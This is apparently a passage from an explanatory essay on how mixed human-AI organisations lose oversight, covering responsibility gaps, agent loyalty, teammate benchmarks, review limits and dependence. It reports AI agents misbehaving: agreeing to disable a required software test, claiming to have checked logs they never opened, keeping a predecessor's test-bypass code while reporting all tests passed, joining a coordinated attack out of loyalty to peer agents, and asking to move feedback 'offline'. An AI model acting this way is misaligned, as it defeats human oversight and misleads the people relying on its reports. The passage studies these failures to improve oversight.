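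Firms can also reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. If AI does a job badly, they have a financial reason to hire people again. Reversing the decision is harder when AI makes a firm more money but serves the public worse, because a firm that goes back to people loses business to rivals that keep using AI. A charity or a firm with little competition could afford to go back, and a government could change the rules for a whole industry. But Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face similar pressure from other countries.

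The scenario also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says it shares this assumption with other accounts of gradual disempowerment. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, but there has been little sign of one.

### Who is responsible for a mixed organisation's decisions

Christian List, who worked with Philip Pettit on how groups can contradict themselves, compared group agents with AI systems in a 2021 paper. He told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that an agent must have goals, represent its environment, and be able to act on that environment to pursue its goals. By this definition, a well-organised firm can be an agent, unlike a crowd moving through a square. List therefore considers group agents the first artificial agents, and the Roman Catholic Church one of the oldest that survive. He thinks our experience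 with group agents gives us a template for AI, although not all of it will apply.

The template is most useful for dealing with what philosophers call responsibility gaps. Suppose a bank's AI turns down thousands of sound loan applications because of a pattern nobody noticed. The developer tested the system properly, the manager followed procedure and the directors relied on both, so perhaps no individual is to blame. Corporate liability fills the gap by making the bank pay. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* notes that some philosophers deny that a group can be morally responsible. A court can still order compensation without settling that question.

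A mixed organisation would then answer for its decisions whether a person or an AI made them. This is a good rule for compensating victims, and it removes any advantage in blaming the software. It works less well as a deterrent if the organisation has little to lose. A court can strip a company of its assets, but List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. An AI-only firm with £1 million in the bank could do £100 million of damage, so the law might have to make the owners buy insurance before the firm could operate.

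Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that others impose on them, whereas living things have their own. If so, there is usually a person or company behind an AI's purposes whom a court could hold to account, though it may be hard to identify the right one. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) warns that people looking back on a collective action may blame a visible leader who was not its main source. In an organisation of people and AI, they could easily blame the manager whose name is on the approval form.

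### Whose wishes a workplace agent serves

Mollick asks whether an AI colleague is loyal to the employee using it, her boss, the company or rules set by the AI's developer. He suspects power may go to whoever works hardest to convince the AI. In their field study, Qadri and colleagues found the same uncertainty about who controlled the agent. Some people asserted their authority by calling it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". When an engineering lead told the agent in the team's channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking to take that kind of feedback "offline".

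*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 19 models respond to difficult teammates. Its benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. A model first does each task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it can solve alone count towards its score. It then does the task in a small team, once with a teammate that behaves well and three times with one that causes trouble. The troublesome teammate follows a script, and AI judges choose its next line by classifying the model's last message.

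In the tasks about conflict, the model has to divide resources with a teammate, with instructions to find the split that has the highest combined value for both sides. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 after the other group's leader threatened to walk away.

This was typical of the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found the best split every time when working alone. With a cooperative teammate, they found it 84 per cent of the time and accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 6 per cent of runs. When the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave, they accepted its weaker offer in 81 per cent of runs. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the weaker offer 90 per cent of the time at its default setting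 and 96 per cent when it reasoned more.

Even with these concessions, the deals kept 95 per cent of the best combined value, and giving way may be sensible if the alternative is no deal. But a small loss for the team can come with a larger shift between its members. A split worth 37 points instead of 39 could leave one side five points better off and the other seven points worse off. If the same employee pushes every time, the agent could end up working mainly for her without anyone deciding that it should.

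The conflict tasks don't show what an agent would do if two managers gave it opposite orders. People also give way to difficult colleagues, so it would help to compare their scores with the agents' scores. *CoworkerBench* (2026) allows this comparison by putting people in the agent's place in a simulated workplace where colleagues have different levels of authority and conflicting interests.

Agents were much firmer about safety. The flagship models passed at least 93 per cent of the tests in which a teammate pressed for a dangerous shortcut or asked them to go along with misconduct. An AI driver or clerk might therefore refuse the factory manager as a person would. But when one teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22 per cent of runs, and when several backed the request it agreed in 43 to 48 per cent. With 15 neutral colleagues present,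 it agreed in only 8 per cent, so the increase came from the colleagues' support rather than their number. The flagship models from OpenAI and Google never agreed. A company that replaces its staff with AI therefore relies partly on the model's developer to make sure its agents refuse dangerous or improper requests.

Giving each person a separate agent doesn't solve the problem. *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents often worked less well than one coordinator for everyone, partly because some people's requests never reached or influenced the agents. But the company still needs to tell a single coordinator whose wishes come first.

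### What a group of AI instances values

"An AI" can mean a model's weights, one running copy, or a personality that several models share. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, points out that we can't use any of these to identify who is acting when many copies work together. If we wanted to make a deal with such a group, for example, we wouldn't know who could agree to it. He proposes treating any group of AI instances that takes coordinated action as an organisation, and asking about its power and values as we would about a firm's.

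This is a sensible way to describe the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026. According to METR's investigation, which Wu and colleagues quote, the agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A test of one agent working alone could easily miss that inclination. We usually judge a firm's values by what it does when two of its goals conflict, and researchers could test a whole group of agents in the same way.

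Variengien thinks a lot depends on what the agents regard as themselves. Suppose two rival companies run copies of the same model. The companies can compete normally if each copy identifies with its own team, but copies that identify with the model might cooperate with each other against both employers. His proposal helps to frame such questions, but we can't answer them by studying human organisations, because employees are not copies of their counterparts at a rival firm.

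### When people can no longer check the work

Kulveit and colleagues leave open at what points people's influence becomes critically weak. One candidate is the point at which people can no longer tell whether the AI's work is good. A company could measure how close it is to that point by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Work can become impossible to check because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. *Workerville* (2026) notes that someone who delegates to an AI agent typically doesn't see everything the agent does. Reviewing a random sample of decisions helps when there are too many to check. If one decision in 100 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad decision. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the chance is 3 per cent, so the sample would probably miss a rare disaster. Sampling doesn't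 help if the reviewers can't recognise a bad decision.

A company might ask AI to do the checking, but Wu and colleagues found that this can fail abruptly as the work grows. They gave models their teammates' code and test logs, in which one teammate had deleted entries to hide a forbidden change. Sometimes a model opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Across two Claude models, this never happened with one or four teammates, but it happened in 21 per cent of runs with eight and 74 per cent with sixteen. Google's model did it in 6 per cent of runs with sixteen, while the two OpenAI models opened every log.

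In control tests, the flagship models always reported the deletion if they opened the altered log, so they could spot the problem but hadn't looked. A manager who read only their reports would have had no warning as the team grew, but could have found out by recording which files the reviewer opened.

Where AI's work becomes too difficult for people to check, they will probably lose that ability in one kind of work at a time. They may never lose it in mathematics, because a proof checker does the checking for them. But if a company switched to a much better model, several departments at once could become unable to judge the results.

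### When decisions come faster than review

Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, traces many worries about AI to the slowness of human systems and processes. If every decision has to wait for approval, slow reviewers create a queue. A company can remove the queue by letting the AI act first, but people will then see only some of its decisions if it makes them faster than they can review them. Reviewers who can examine 100 decisions a day will see half if the AI makes 200 and a tenth if it makes 1,000.

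That decline is gradual, but the rule change that allows it can happen overnight. For example, a company might stop requiring the AI to get permission and let it act unless somebody objects. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards such changes, because companies with strict human oversight would be slower than their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions is made mostly by AI. How hard a decision is to undo also matters, because people can review a reversible one later. A purchasing agent that spends £1,000 a minute could commit £1.44 million between daily reviews, but only £60,000 between hourly ones. A spending limit would protect the company equally well without more frequent reviews.

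Formal approval can also hide that people have fallen behind. A manager who signs off 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The company should therefore record how long she spends on them and how often she rejects bad decisions planted to test her.

### When the organisation cannot run without AI

A company can depend on something and still keep control. Most companies would stop without electricity, but their electricity suppliers don't direct them, because anyone can tell whether the power is on. Dependence on AI is more serious when the company also can't check the AI's work. Even if the directors came to distrust the AI, they couldn't switch it off, because the company would stop without it.

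The most direct way for a company to test whether it can manage without its AI is to switch the AI off in one department for a day, as hospitals test their backup generators, and measure how much work still gets done. It should also compare how long it could survive without the AI with how long replacing it would take. Suppose 100 people and an AI system do work that used to occupy 1,000 people. If the company has enough cash for four months but would need a year to hire and train the other 900, it already depends on the AI to survive.

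The company might not have noticed crossing the threshold, because staff leave a few at a time and the skills of those who remain fade slowly. The damage appears only when the AI fails or the company has a reason to withdraw it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in whole societies in much the same way, as small disruptions that weaken a system until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

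A company can also get closer to the threshold while keeping all its staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If students stop training as accountants, a company that wants to go back to human accountants may find nobody to hire at any salary.

Replacing one AI with another is easier than going back to people, and it makes a company less dependent on any one supplier, but it doesn't undo what the first AI did. Wu and colleagues had models take over work in which a weaker model had cheated or falsified a record. The flagship models passed 81 per cent of these tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a line of code that its predecessor had added to get past a faulty test, and reported that all the tests passed. A company that changes models because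 it distrusts the old one would still need somebody who can find the faults the old model left in its work.
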